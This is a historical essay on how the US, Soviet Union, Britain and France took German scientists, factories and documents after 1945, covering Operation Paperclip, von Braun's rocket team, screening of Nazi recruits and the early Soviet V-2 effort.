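# The capture of German engineers, scientists and factories after the Second World War

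## What the victors took from Germany, and on what terms

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied the country and carried off much of its technology. They took scientists and engineers, machine tools and entire factories, rockets and jet engines, patents and drawings, platinum and uranium. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (Cassidy, 2019) reviews a history of the episode by Douglas O'Reagan, who calls it "the largest-scale technology transfer program in history".

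The main question is whether the people or the machines were more valuable to the victors. In 1947 the nuclear physicist Werner Kliefoth was mayor of Heidenheim, a town in the American zone to which the US Army had moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena. He wrote that year that Germany could rebuild its dismantled factories but could not replace lost scientific talent (Hagmann, 2023, *Physicists as reparations?*).

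That is a German view of what Germany lost, though, and the victors did not necessarily gain as much. A captured lathe could be used in any workshop with power and an operator, whereas an aerodynamicist needed a wind tunnel, instrument makers and a ministry that wanted an aircraft. According to Cassidy's summary, O'Reagan found that technology transfer could not succeed without skilled people, but that many of the scientists whom the victors moved had too little to do because nobody needed their work.

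### Four zones and two agreements

The Allies agreed on how to divide Germany before they conquered it. A protocol signed in London in September 1944 set out a Soviet zone in the east, a British zone in the north-west and an American zone in the south. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin added a French zone at the Yalta conference in February 1945. *Excerpts from the Protocol of the Proceedings of the Yalta (Crimea) Conference* (German History in Documents and Images, 1945) records that it was to be formed from parts of the British and American zones.

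At Yalta, the Allies also agreed that Germany would pay reparations in kind, meaning in equipment, goods or labour instead of money. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on German Reparation* (1947) lists three forms of payment. The victors could remove machinery, ships, rolling stock and company shares within two years of the surrender, "chiefly for purpose of destroying the war potential of Germany". They could also claim yearly deliveries from current production and use German labour.

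The Soviet government proposed reparations totalling 20 billion dollars, with half for itself. Roosevelt and Stalin only passed the figure to a reparations commission in Moscow as "a basis for discussion", though later accounts often treat it as agreed. The British delegation wanted no figure mentioned. The 20 billion covered only removals and deliveries, and nobody put a price on labour.

Nobody set a monetary value on knowledge either. The Yalta list omits patents, drawings and research results, which the western armies were already collecting as military intelligence. The US Army's Ordnance Department had sent teams to combat areas to gather enemy equipment as early as 1942, according to *Covert Legions* (Boghardt, 2022), an official history of American army intelligence in Germany.

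When the three governments met again at Potsdam in July and August 1945, they divided the reparations claims by territory and did not set a total. Under the terms in the Truman Library's *Report on the Tripartite Conference of Berlin* (1945), the Soviet Union would meet its own claims and Poland's from the Soviet zone and certain German assets abroad. The United States, Britain and the other claimants would draw on the western zones. Each zone commander held supreme authority in his own zone, and the four commanders sat together as a Control Council for matters that affected the whole country.

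Much German heavy industry lay in the west, however, so the Soviet Union also got a claim on industrial equipment there that the German peacetime economy did not need. It would receive 15 percent of this surplus in exchange for food, coal, timber and other goods of equal value, and another 10 percent free of charge. In the same agreement, it gave up any claim to shares in western German firms, to captured gold and to most German assets abroad.

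The bargain's weak point was the word "surplus". The Control Council had six months to decide how much equipment Germany could spare, but the commander of the zone that held the equipment had final approval. An American general could therefore stop a shipment from the American zone whatever the percentages were, while no western general had that power in the Soviet zone. Possession of the equipment mattered more than any agreed share, so the exact position of the zone borders mattered a great deal.

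### The kinds of prize

In the summer of 1945 Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander in Germany, sent Stalin a complaint listing what American and British forces had removed from places they were about to hand over. The list is one of the best inventories of what was worth taking. Edwin Pauley, in *The Representative on the Allied Commission on Reparations (Pauley) to the President*, forwarded it to Truman, calling it a "smoke screen" for much larger Soviet removals. But Pauley's staff judged the list "probably largely correct".

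More than half of the entries involve people. Zhukov reported the loss of 28 engineers from the Leuna synthetic fuel works and 26 leading chemical engineers from the rubber plant at Schkopau. Many at Schkopau protested, and the Americans made them leave by force. Production machinery appears less often, and the largest item is 200 metal-cutting machine tools from an aviation instrument plant at Morsleben. The entries also include prototypes and parts, which an engineer can measure, test and copy. At Schönebeck, the departing troops removed 50 jet engines from finished He 162 fighters. They also took crates of documents, including all the papers on a new BMW jet engine at Unseburg, and the engine's chief designer left too. The materials taken were small and precious: a suitcase of platinum from Leuna and the entire radium and polonium stock of a physics institute at Weida.

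Zhukov's list includes many experts and documents, while Pauley complained that the Soviets were shipping whole plants, down to sewing machines and farm equipment. This difference need not reflect a national preference, because the Americans were leaving within weeks and had no time to pack up a chemical works. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) finds that the Soviet programme took about three thousand specialists and depended on them much more heavily than the western Allies, who brought over only a few hundred and relied mainly on documents.

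The victors had two motives for these removals, which American officials called "exploitation" and "denial". Exploitation meant taking people, plant or papers in order to use them. Denial meant taking or moving them so that a rival could not. One removal could serve both ends. At the Gustloff works in Kahla, according to Zhukov, the original drawings of the Me 262 jet fighter were taken west, which was exploitation, and the remaining copies were burned, which was denial. Mick writes that Britain held Germany's leading nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, a country house, to keep them out of Soviet reach. Hagmann describes an American memorandum of 1949 that named Austrian scientists whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs", among them Erwin Schrödinger and Lise Meitner. A specialist taken for denial might do no useful work and still be worth the trouble, so the value of such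 people is hard to judge from what they produced.

Tacit knowledge helps explain why the same prize could be worth a lot to one country and little to another. It is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A bread recipe gives the weight of flour and water, but an experienced baker can feel when the dough needs a little more water, and a beginner who can't will bake a dense loaf. Much industrial work, such as grinding a lens or welding a combustion chamber, depends on the same kind of skill. A country that took only a factory's drawings had to relearn what the workers knew from practice.

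In the economics of innovation, absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to understand, use and improve a technology from elsewhere. It requires trained engineers, suppliers who can make the right alloys and bearings, and some earlier work in the same field. A country can learn a great deal from a good jet engine if it has already built a poor one. Without that experience, it may not be able to tell which of the engine's features matter.

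### What each victor lacked

The four powers went into Germany with very different needs. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, and the war had wrecked some 1,700 of its towns. It was short of nearly everything, so even ordinary textile machines and railway wagons were worth taking. It also lacked sewing machines, though Pauley treated their removal as a kind of abuse because they had no military use.

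American industry had grown during the war and escaped bombing, so the United States had little use for ordinary German lathes. It wanted to catch up in the few fields where it was behind. Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, put the German lead in rockets, jet engines, synthetic fuels and supersonics at anywhere from two to fifteen years, a range so wide that it is closer to an impression than an estimate. Don Smith, a retired American intelligence officer, quotes the remark in an account of the search teams. German scientists were also attractive because, as Hagmann points out, many physicists were leaving government laboratories for universities and companies, and American graduates could not fill all the posts.

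Britain had technology of its own, including jet engines in service, but the war had left it deep in debt, and Cassidy describes its economy as bankrupt. Britain could not easily afford to feed an occupation zone whose industry was idle, and British officials wanted German science and industry working again to support the British economy. This limited how much Britain could gain from stripping the zone.

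During the occupation of France, the Germans had requisitioned French machinery and stocks and sent hundreds of thousands of French workers to German factories, so France wanted both equipment and skills. O'Reagan calls its policy "exploitation in place". French students trained in German institutes and German experts visited French firms, which let the French learn from the Germans directly and monitor them. The Soviet Union did some of this too, alongside its removals.

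### The withdrawal from Thuringia and Saxony

American armies had advanced much further east than the planners of 1944 expected. According to Smith, they ended the war holding more than 16,000 square miles of the future Soviet zone, about a third of all the ground they had taken. This area included Thuringia and western Saxony, which contained the underground V-2 rocket factory near Nordhausen, the Zeiss optical works at Jena, and several aircraft and chemical plants.

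Churchill wanted to keep the troops where they were and use the territory as leverage over Stalin's conduct in eastern Europe. Truman and General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, disagreed. They wanted Soviet help against Japan, and the Soviets would not let western troops into Berlin until the Americans and British committed to leave the territory. By 18 June, the date of a telegram in the Churchill Archives Centre, Truman had told Stalin that the troops would start to withdraw on 1 July.

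The American search teams thus had a deadline, and soon they also had conflicting orders. On 5 June the four Allied commanders signed a declaration that required the Germans to hold their war material intact for the victors. The requirement also covered "all factories, plants, shops, research institutions, laboratories", according to the text at CVCE, a digital archive of European history. Smith takes the declaration to mean that everything should stay for whichever power controlled the zone. On 9 June the American and British Combined Chiefs of Staff decided that it was "undesirable" to leave the Russians equipment of vital importance.

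Some officers had not waited for either document. Major James Hamill, who ran the removal at Nordhausen, recalled being told that officially nothing could leave, but that he should unofficially take all he could "without making it too obvious that we've looted the place". The teams at first expected Soviet troops on 1 June, and Hamill's nine trains, carrying parts for about 100 V-2s, left between 22 and 31 May. The Soviet engineers who arrived later found enough shells and tanks for 15 or 20 missiles but no usable engines or guidance instruments.

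The handover began on 1 July, which histories often give as the date of the whole handover. Robert Murphy, Eisenhower's political adviser, cabled the timetable to Washington on 30 June (*The Political Adviser in Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*, 1945). Soviet scouting parties were to enter twelve towns on 1 July and the last western troops were to leave on 4 July, with the two armies staying three to five kilometres apart. Soviet units reached Weimar and Erfurt on 3 July and held all of Thuringia by 6 July, according to *Thuringia under American Occupation*, a history from the state's civic education office, the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen.

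The Americans had first pick of some of the most advanced plants in Germany, but for less than three months. The Soviet Union got the buildings and whatever was too heavy or too well hidden to move. Neither side freely chose this arrangement, and any comparison of what the two countries took has to allow for that.

The western Allies also competed with each other. At Völkenrode, an aeronautical research centre that was due to pass to the British, Colonel Donald Putt of the US Army Air Forces used two bombers to fly out test equipment and papers at night until the British discovered it.

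### Measuring what the prizes yielded

Theodore von Kármán, Arnold's scientific adviser, made an early attempt to value captured technology when he visited Völkenrode. He estimated that its material on jet engines would speed up American development by six to nine months. Time saved is a natural measure of such technology, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on how fast the receiver would have progressed alone. Von Kármán was making a forecast on the spot. Better evidence comes from the state of the receiver's own programme at the time of the capture, or from the progress of a rival that lacked the captured material.

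The output that the victors achieved is easier to check. It can be measured in rockets that flew, engines that passed their tests, or tonnes of metal from a reassembled works, but not in wagons that crossed the border. According to O'Reagan, many of the buildings that the Soviets shipped home stayed in pieces because the blueprints were missing. Even a plant that ran again was worth moving only if it yielded more than the Soviets would have gained by leaving it in Germany and taking its products as reparations.

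The hardest test is whether the receiving country could improve what it had taken, because a copy of a 1944 rocket or jet engine was valuable in 1946 but much less so by 1950. Its own engineers needed to be able to design the next model, and still be able to do so after the Germans had gone home.

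## Operation Paperclip: the rocket team and the other recruits

Operation Paperclip brought several hundred German and Austrian specialists to the United States after the war. It is famous for the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the V-2 and later developed the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. But most of the recruits were not rocket engineers, and von Braun's team spent almost five years in Texas before it started work on a missile that entered service.

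### From wartime loan to immigration

The programme began as a temporary measure for the war against Japan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved it in July 1945 under the code name Overcast. Under the terms quoted in Hunt's *Secret Agenda* (1991), the services could bring over a few "chosen, rare minds" whose skills they could not fully exploit in Europe, and had to return them to Germany as soon as the work was done. The terms barred known or alleged war criminals.

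Japan surrendered within weeks, but the services kept the specialists. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*, protests against employing former enemies forced a name change in March 1946, though other accounts date it to November 1945. The name Paperclip came from the paperclips that officers attached to the files of the people they most wanted. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), a small office under the Joint Chiefs, ran the programme and compiled the files.

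The programme became an immigration programme in the summer of 1946. The CIA's *German Scientists* (1950) records that on 17 July General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Germany, recommended moving specialists of military importance to the United States with their families. In September President Truman approved an expanded Paperclip for up to 1,000 people. The specialists came without visas and lived at first in military custody. In 1949 the Army sent one of them, the electrical engineer Hans Ziegler, to Niagara Falls with an escorting officer so that he could cross into Canada and legally re-enter the United States.

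Paperclip had several successors, including Project 63 and, from 1956, the Defense Scientist Immigration Program. By then the screeners were looking more for communists than for Nazis, and they gave applicants lie-detector tests. The JIOA closed in 1962.

### How many came

Published totals for Paperclip range from about 640 to 1,700, mostly because they count different things. The lowest is the best supported. Hagmann, who relies on Clarence Lasby's 1971 history of the programme, gives 642 arrivals between May 1945 and December 1952, including a few people who were neither German nor Austrian. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* (2016) reports that 544 German specialists were working in the United States by 1953, which is compatible with Hagmann's total because some recruits had gone home by then.

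The highest figure for the number of recruits is 1,704, the number of names in the JIOA's case files. The National Archives' *Interagency Working Group (IWG)* describes the files as dossiers on people who came to the United States, but Hagmann notes that some of these people never left Europe and others came by different routes. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that about 900 Germans and Austrians came. In his sample of about 230 files, 128 people had immigrated under Paperclip or a successor program, which suggests a total of 900 to 1,000 for the whole collection.

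The popular figure of 1,600 arrivals by 1959 would require more people to have come in the seven years after 1952 than in the seven years before, yet Neufeld's sample contains almost nobody who arrived after 1957. The number may have come from a list of targets or from a count that included families. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Objective List of German and Austrian Scientists* (1947) contained 1,600 names, but these were targets, and most of them had not come by 1952. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memo for a federal inquiry, gives at least 1,600 "scientists and their dependents". Including families could easily explain the higher figure, since 516 recruits and 1,063 of their relatives, 1,579 people in all, eventually became American citizens.

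The best figures seem to be about 640 specialists by the end of 1952 and about 900 by the late 1950s. The second could be too low, because Hunt found JIOA records of 267 arrivals between 1958 and 1960 and believes many files were later destroyed.

### The V-2 team in the desert

Wernher von Braun's team chose to surrender to the Americans. As the Red Army approached Peenemünde, the rocket research centre on the Baltic coast, von Braun took part of the staff south to Bavaria. In early May 1945 his brother Magnus rode a bicycle up to an American sentry, Private Fred Schneikert, and said that the inventor of the V-2 wanted to surrender. Schneikert told him he was nuts, but took him into custody. Major Robert Staver of Army Ordnance already had Wernher von Braun at the top of a list of wanted scientists.

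The Army also had the parts for about 100 V-2s that Major Hamill's trains had carried out of Nordhausen. It recovered the Peenemünde documents that the rocket team had hidden, which weighed nearly 14 tons according to History of Information. The United States thus had the designers, drawings and hardware of the same weapon, a combination the victors seldom managed to get.

The Army offered contracts to 127 of the Germans. Von Braun and a few others landed near Boston in September 1945 and went first to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where they sorted the captured material. The team then gathered at Fort Bliss, a post outside El Paso, Texas, near the new firing range at White Sands, New Mexico.

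The Army put the General Electric Company, not the Germans, in charge of the firings. The company had been working on guided missiles under a contract called Hermes since the Allies learned of the V-2. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America* reports that the first missile, fired on 16 April 1946, lost its guidance and a fin and crashed after climbing 3.4 miles. The second rose 70 miles on 10 May, the first American launch into space. As General Electric's staff gained experience, they needed the Germans less. The Army had expected a brief campaign, but more than 70 rebuilt V-2s had flown from White Sands by 1952.

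Colonel Holger Toftoy, who ran the Army's rocket programme, offered space in the nose cones to American scientists. The physicist James Van Allen put a cosmic-ray detector in the first missiles, inside a heavy steel cylinder. He hoped the cylinder would survive the impact, but after the May flight a search party found a huge crater surrounded by metal shards. The scientists then tried separating the nose from the rocket in flight, and discovered by accident that the rocket's body, no longer streamlined, tumbled and fell slowly enough to stay recognisable. In October 1946 a Navy team recovered an instrument from a tail fin. It contained the first record of the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum from above most of the atmosphere. The Germans could not have supplied this knowledge, which American researchers obtained using German hardware.

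The Germans' own main task at Fort Bliss was Hermes II, an experimental cruise missile meant to ride on top of a V-2, but it never became a weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Harold Turner, the first commander at White Sands, wanted weapons "of greater power and greater range than any other nation can produce" (White Sands Missile Range Museum, *Operation Paperclip at Fort Bliss*, 2022). But military budgets had collapsed after the war, and nobody was yet prepared to pay for such weapons.

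### From the Redstone to the Moon

The team's prospects improved in 1950. In April the Army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, and in June the Korean War broke out. Von Braun won permission to develop the Redstone, a missile meant to carry an atomic bomb about 200 miles.

Von Braun's new rocket needed a more powerful engine than the V-2's, and he found one at North American Aviation, a California aircraft company that was developing it for the Navaho cruise missile. North American had started from the V-2. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2020), American engineers examined captured V-2s, sometimes together with the Germans, before designing their own engines. The V-2's roughly spherical combustion chamber, with 18 burner cups on top, was complicated and costly to make. North American replaced it with a plain cylinder and a flat injector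 plate. The new engine had half the mass and a third more thrust, or about 2.7 times as much thrust per kilogram. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution* lists the V-2's thrust as 56,000 pounds and the American engine's as 75,000 in its first version and 120,000 later.

North American clearly improved on the German engine it had acquired. It could do so because it had experienced engineers, an Air Force contract, the engine itself to take apart and access to its designers at Fort Bliss. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, quotes the company's president, Leland Atwood, as recalling that it got involved with von Braun's team "very early on".

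The Redstone first flew in August 1953. A version with extra upper stages, confusingly named Jupiter-C, launched the first American satellite in January 1958, a few months after the Soviet Sputnik and weeks after the Navy's Vanguard rocket had blown up. Two more Redstones carried Alan Shepard and Virgil Grissom into space in 1961. The Jupiter missile had an engine with 150,000 pounds of thrust, built by Rocketdyne, North American's engine division. *MSFC Propulsion Center of Excellence*, a NASA history page, traces the engine back through the Navaho to the V-2, but by then little of the V-2 engine's design remained. The Jupiter engine burned kerosene instead of alcohol, and its chamber wall was made of thin tubes through which fuel flowed to cool it.

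In 1960 the team moved to the new space agency, NASA, and became the core of its Marshall Space Flight Center at Huntsville. According to NASA, the first stage of the Saturn V had five Rocketdyne F-1 engines, each producing 1.5 million pounds of thrust. Together the engines produced as much thrust as 134 V-2s. Boeing, North American and Douglas built the rocket's three stages. Only about 118 of Marshall's several thousand employees were Germans from Peenemünde, though they held many of the senior posts.

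Some Americans who worked with the Germans give them nearly all the credit. In U.S. Army's *German Rocket Site Launches U.S. Space Program*, Ed Buckbee, who worked with von Braun at Huntsville, credits him with making the Moon landing possible and says that the Germans taught a generation of Americans about rockets. Teaching was probably their main contribution after 1950. They knew how to make engines, tanks, pumps and guidance work together in one large vehicle, and they had learned it from hundreds of failures that no drawing recorded. They also brought their way of working, and the historian Brian Crim argues in Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* that they rebuilt Peenemünde in America. At Huntsville, as at Peenemünde, one government organisation designed, built and tested its own rockets. Marshall's inspections were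 strict. American Spacecraft's *Concepts and Origins* counts 20 flights by Saturn rockets of three types before Apollo 11 left for the Moon in July 1969.

But the timing of these successes suggests that the team could do little without money. It produced no useful weapon on the small budgets of the late 1940s, and flew the Redstone about three years after the Korean War began. The Saturn V came only once Congress was paying for a race to the Moon. Much of the technology that made missiles useful was also new. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, Neufeld argues that the V-2 came too early, before the warheads, larger engines and guidance that would justify a ballistic missile.

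The Air Force developed its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, without von Braun's team, which provides a partial test of how much the United States needed him. Convair designed the missile, and North American supplied the engines. This suggests that the United States would have had long-range missiles anyway, and that the V-2 engine may have mattered to more of its rockets than von Braun's team did. The case for the team is stronger for the Saturn V, because no other American group had its experience of managing such large rockets, but it is hard to know how many years the team saved.

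### Aircraft, satellites and microchips

The Air Force recruited more Paperclip specialists than any other service, about 260 by 1952. It sent most of them to Wright Field in Ohio, where laboratory staff were reluctant to use them. The staff's attitude changed when a wind tunnel broke down and Rudolph Gothert, a German wind-tunnel expert, soon had it working perfectly. The laboratories had thousands of captured documents by then, but they still needed someone who knew from experience what to look for.

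In other cases the Germans confirmed what Americans already suspected. Researchers at Langley Field in Virginia were secretly studying swept wings, which reduce drag near the speed of sound. German test data, and a conversation between von Kármán and the aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann, convinced Boeing's chief aerodynamicist that the idea was sound. Alexander Lippisch's work on triangular "delta" wings contributed to several American fighters and a bomber.

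Colonel Harold Watson, who had led the teams that collected German aircraft, claimed in 1981 that the captured knowledge moved American research ahead by four and a half to five years. Von Kármán had forecast a gain of only six to nine months for jet engines. Watson was judging the whole field, but he was also judging his own work, decades later. The swept wing suggests a smaller gain than he claimed, because Langley was already working toward it.

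Later recruits were often less useful. In March 1951 the commandant of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine wrote that some of its first Paperclip scientists had been of "real value", but that the 1949 arrivals were generally less competent and needed culling. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found the letter among the school's requests for more Germans.

The Army Signal Corps, which was responsible for communications, had one of the largest groups of recruits outside aviation and rocketry. At least 50 specialists worked at its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, between 1947 and 1962. Hagmann quotes the laboratories' director of research, Harold Zahl, who counted 11 of the first 16 still there after twenty years.

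Hans Ziegler, the engineer who went to Niagara Falls, was one of them. During the war he had developed fuses for bombs and shells at a porcelain company in Bavaria. At Fort Monmouth he worked on generators and transformers, and from the mid-1950s on electronics for satellites. He pressed for the use in space of solar cells, which Bell Laboratories had developed in 1954, and helped to make it practical. Solar cells can power a satellite's radio for years, while batteries alone last only weeks. Vanguard 1, launched in March 1958, was the first satellite to carry solar cells. Ziegler ended his career as director of a laboratory with 400 staff.

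Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, had the larger effect on industry. He had studied selenium rectifiers, early semiconductor devices that let current flow in one direction, and joined the Signal Corps in June 1947, months before Bell Laboratories made the first transistor. In 1952 he left for the Sprague Electric Company, which paid better. There he solved a problem that stood in the way of the integrated circuit, a set of components made in a single piece of semiconductor. Current leaks between the components through the shared material, and the circuit fails. In a 1959 patent application, Lehovec described placing p–n junctions between the components. A p–n junction is a boundary between semiconductor with an excess of electrons and semiconductor with a shortage, and it conducts current in only one direction. Two junctions back to back block current both ways, so the components are electrically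 separate. Hagmann calls this one of the key contributions to the integrated circuit.

The Army got none of this directly. Lehovec filed the patent twelve years after he arrived and seven years after he left government work, in a field that barely existed when the Signal Corps hired him. No recruiter could have predicted the invention, which also depended on his freedom to change employers. A captured machine could not have produced it. The Radio Corporation of America recruited the physicist Herbert Kroemer, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on semiconductors, through ordinary hiring in 1953. The JIOA only helped to speed up his visa.

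### Recruiting to keep people from the Soviets

The United States recruited the first rocket and aircraft specialists mainly to use their knowledge. Keeping specialists from other powers became more important later, after the Army had tried and failed to do so inside Germany. By 1947 the Army had evacuated about 1,800 specialists and 3,700 relatives from Thuringia and Saxony. It put most of them in country villages that had no laboratories, paid them a stipend and made them report to the police twice a week. In February 1946 the chemist Roger Adams, an adviser to the American military government, complained that hundreds of scientists were unemployed or in detention camps while the Americans favoured war researchers, according to the news report *U.S., British battle Russians in sinister 'game' for scientists* (1946).

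In May 1950 a CIA official called the denial programme "almost a complete failure". The Soviet Union had taken many leading nuclear scientists before the programme got going, and the United States had no firm policy for the rest and too few jobs to offer. In one case the official described, Josef Schintlmeister, an Austrian nuclear physicist in Soviet employment, came to the American zone to recruit colleagues. The Americans could not find a post for him. They considered kidnapping him and discussed ways to compromise him with the Soviets, but he went back to Russia. The official concluded that closing borders was useless unless scientists had good work and good pay on the western side. The same failure had led McNarney to propose moving people to America.

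Efforts to keep scientists from the Soviets could have little to do with any plan to use them. When the JIOA asked for the names of Austrian scientists, CIA's *Nominations of Austrian Scientists to Critical List* (1949) supplied 28, most of them physicists or chemists with some link to nuclear research. It sorted them by where they lived and how much their loss to the Soviets would matter. The top group in Austria had six people, including Hans Thirring, a Viennese physicist who, according to the CIA, was devoting all his efforts to pacifism and philosophy. Another was Georg Stetter, who was working on a device to remove coal dust from the air in mines. Schrödinger and Meitner, who lived in Dublin and Stockholm, were on the list only because the CIA did not want them to return to Austria.

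In November 1946 General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that he did not want foreign scientists working on the American atomic programme. He strongly recommended keeping foreign physicists away from it because he thought they would threaten its secrecy, but he did not mind if a few carefully chosen physicists settled in the United States and worked on something else.

Edith Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, was on the CIA's second-rank list. In Vienna she was making simple medicines and kitchen scouring powder. She came to the United States in June 1953 and lived in a New York hotel while the JIOA looked for an employer for her. Most government laboratories were not interested, so the agency wrote to more than 20 large companies, including Shell and Ford. Monsanto hired her as an analytical chemist in January 1954. Her recruitment had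 achieved denial the day she left Vienna, but exploitation of her skills took months to begin, and then it benefited a chemical company.

By then officials were open about recruiting specialists to keep them from the Soviet Union. A CIA file note, *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State, on 22 August 1951* (1951), refers to Project 63 as the JIOA's "Denial Program". In CIA's *Project 63 Personnel Now in the U. S* (1952), the head of the JIOA admits that the armed services have no post for one professor already in the country, and hopes that Purdue University will take him. Many of the later recruits had come mainly for this reason, to deny them to the Soviet Union, so including them in an average makes Paperclip's yield look poorer.

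### Slave labour and the screening of recruits

The factory near Nordhausen that supplied the White Sands missiles had used slave labour. The SS held prisoners at the adjoining concentration camp, Mittelbau-Dora, and made them work on V-2s underground. Mick writes that thousands died of exhaustion or were killed by the guards. American troops who reached the area in April 1945 found several hundred survivors, all very sick.

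The leading rocket engineers knew about the conditions. According to Mick, they regularly visited the tunnels, and two of them had explicitly asked for prisoners: Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket programme for the German army, and the engineer Arthur Rudolph. Von Braun had belonged to the Nazi Party since 1937 and the SS since 1940. The Gestapo briefly arrested him in 1944 for saying that he would rather build spaceships, and after the war the team cited this arrest as proof that its aims had been peaceful. Mick rejects this because the team had worked hard to produce a weapon and cared more about output than about the people who made it.

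Walter Jessel, a German Jew in American service, screened the rocket team in June 1945. Crim finds that the early reports described the team members' arrogance, duplicity and ideology with remarkable accuracy, but that the Army largely ignored these warnings.

American policy was to keep out "ardent Nazis", a standard loose enough to admit ordinary party members. Captain Bosquet Wev, the Navy officer who ran the JIOA, wanted it looser. In 1948 he told his superiors that most German scientists had belonged to the party or one of its affiliates, and that with very few exceptions circumstances had forced them to join. He wrote to the State Department that worrying about Nazi ties was "beating a dead Nazi horse" now that communism was the greater threat. He also argued for less scrutiny on the grounds that the Russians might get the scientists if the government kept delaying.

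Some officials went further and altered the files. In the 1980s Linda Hunt and the British journalist Tom Bower drew wide attention to evidence that officials had rewritten unfavourable security reports so that recruits could stay. *Our German Scientists* blames the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, but that agency closed in October 1945 and the JIOA compiled the dossiers. The historian John Gimbel disputed a broader claim in both books, that the programme as a whole brought in people with serious Nazi records illegally and against Truman's orders. Wev's letters give Gimbel some support, since Wev argued for leniency in writing to other departments, but they do not excuse changing the evidence that those departments were supposed to judge. Von Braun's dossier never reached the National Archives.

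The case of Hubertus Strughold, who had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine, shows how weak the screening could be. An intelligence report of April 1947 concluded from his successful career under Hitler that he must have been "in full accord with Nazism". Colleagues described him as indifferent to politics or opposed to the Nazis, and Wev approved his security certificate in September 1948. On a 1952 form that asked whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organisation, Strughold answered "Not in my opinion". He denied involvement in wartime experiments on human beings, but historians later linked him to them, and in 2013 the Space Medicine Association retired the award named after him.

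The programme also met opposition at the time. Albert Einstein wrote to Truman in 1946 to object to it, and in 1947 the Federation of American Scientists called the Germans' presence "an affront" to those who had fought the war. Supporters answered that national security came first. Major General Hugh Knerr, who helped set up the Air Force's recruitment, had written that "pride and face-saving have no place in national insurance".

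The security argument is strongest for the rocket team, whose skills were rare and which the Soviet Union also wanted. It does much less to justify hurried or dishonest screening. The team was in American custody from May 1945 and had no urgent work until 1950, so investigators had five years to question survivors of Dora and compare their accounts with the engineers'. They could have done so without sending anyone within Soviet reach.

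Georg Rickhey, a former official at the factory, was the only Paperclip recruit to stand trial for what had happened there. He went back to Germany in 1947 to face an American military court, which acquitted him. Rudolph stayed in the United States and managed the Saturn V programme for NASA in the 1960s. He left the country in 1984, after Justice Department investigators discovered his part in the persecution of prisoners, and gave up his American citizenship. According to Hunt, Congressman James Traficant told a group of Rudolph's friends from Huntsville in 1990 that a "powerful Jewish lobby" was behind his troubles.

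## Operation Osoaviakhim and the Soviet copy of the V-2

The Soviet Union began its long-range missile programme with what the Americans had left behind. Soviet troops took Peenemünde in early May 1945 and found it almost deserted. Engineers and artillery officers arrived from Moscow at the end of the month and spent several days searching heaps of rubbish for clues to how the site had worked. They also questioned the remaining Germans, many of whom had long experience in the workshops, but none was a leading expert on any part of the V-2. Stalin reportedly called it intolerable that his armies had taken Berlin and Peenemünde while the Americans got the rocket engineers.

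The V-2's engine produced 27 tons of thrust, while the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in use produced 1.5 tons. Soviet and German rocket engineers had been about level in the early 1930s, but Stalin's police then arrested many of the leading Soviet designers, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the design of long-range missiles, and the engine designer Valentin Glushko. One member of the Soviet search teams thought that his colleagues were still as clever as the Germans and as advanced in theory, but "miles behind" in turning theory into working machines. Engineers who mainly lacked practical experience could learn a lot from a captured missile.

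In 1944 a small group at a Moscow institute spent two months working out the V-2's layout and trajectory from bent steel, cable and smashed electronics from a German test range in Poland. The group's leader recommended rebuilding the missile. The aviation minister, Alexei Shakhurin, consulted the country's best-known aircraft designers. They saw no military use for rockets in the near future, and Shakhurin broke up the group that November. Several of its members went to Germany in 1945, including Boris Chertok, a 33-year-old guidance engineer whose memoirs are among the main sources for what happened there.

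### Rebuilding the missile in Germany

Chertok reached the underground factory near Nordhausen in mid-July 1945, two weeks after the American troops had left. He moved into a villa in nearby Bleicherode, where von Braun had lived near the end of the war, and helped found Institute Rabe to restore the V-2's guidance system. The name came from the German words for rocket building and development. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, the institute started with 12 Germans and hired dozens more within days, but few of them had ever worked on rockets.

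Chertok sent agents into the American zone to recruit German specialists. They offered high pay and food. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports that they also offered the chance to stay in Germany, which von Braun's team had failed to get from the Americans. Few accepted. The most valuable recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, who had been assistant to the head of the guidance and control laboratory at Peenemünde. He crossed the border at least twice to discuss terms before moving to Bleicherode with his family in September, and he seems to have chosen the Soviets mainly because he did not want to leave Germany. The gyroscope expert Kurt Magnus, the guidance engineer Johannes Hoch and the aerodynamicist Werner Albring also joined. They were able scientists, but none had played a major part in developing the V-2.

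Soviet engineers found more hardware and papers than they had expected after their first visits. At Lehesten, an engine test site in southern Thuringia, they found more than 50 new, tested combustion chambers in an underground store. Vasily Mishin, who had worked on the wreckage from Poland, went to Prague to look for a railway wagon full of missile drawings and found it, along with an office that had coordinated the V-2's suppliers in four countries.

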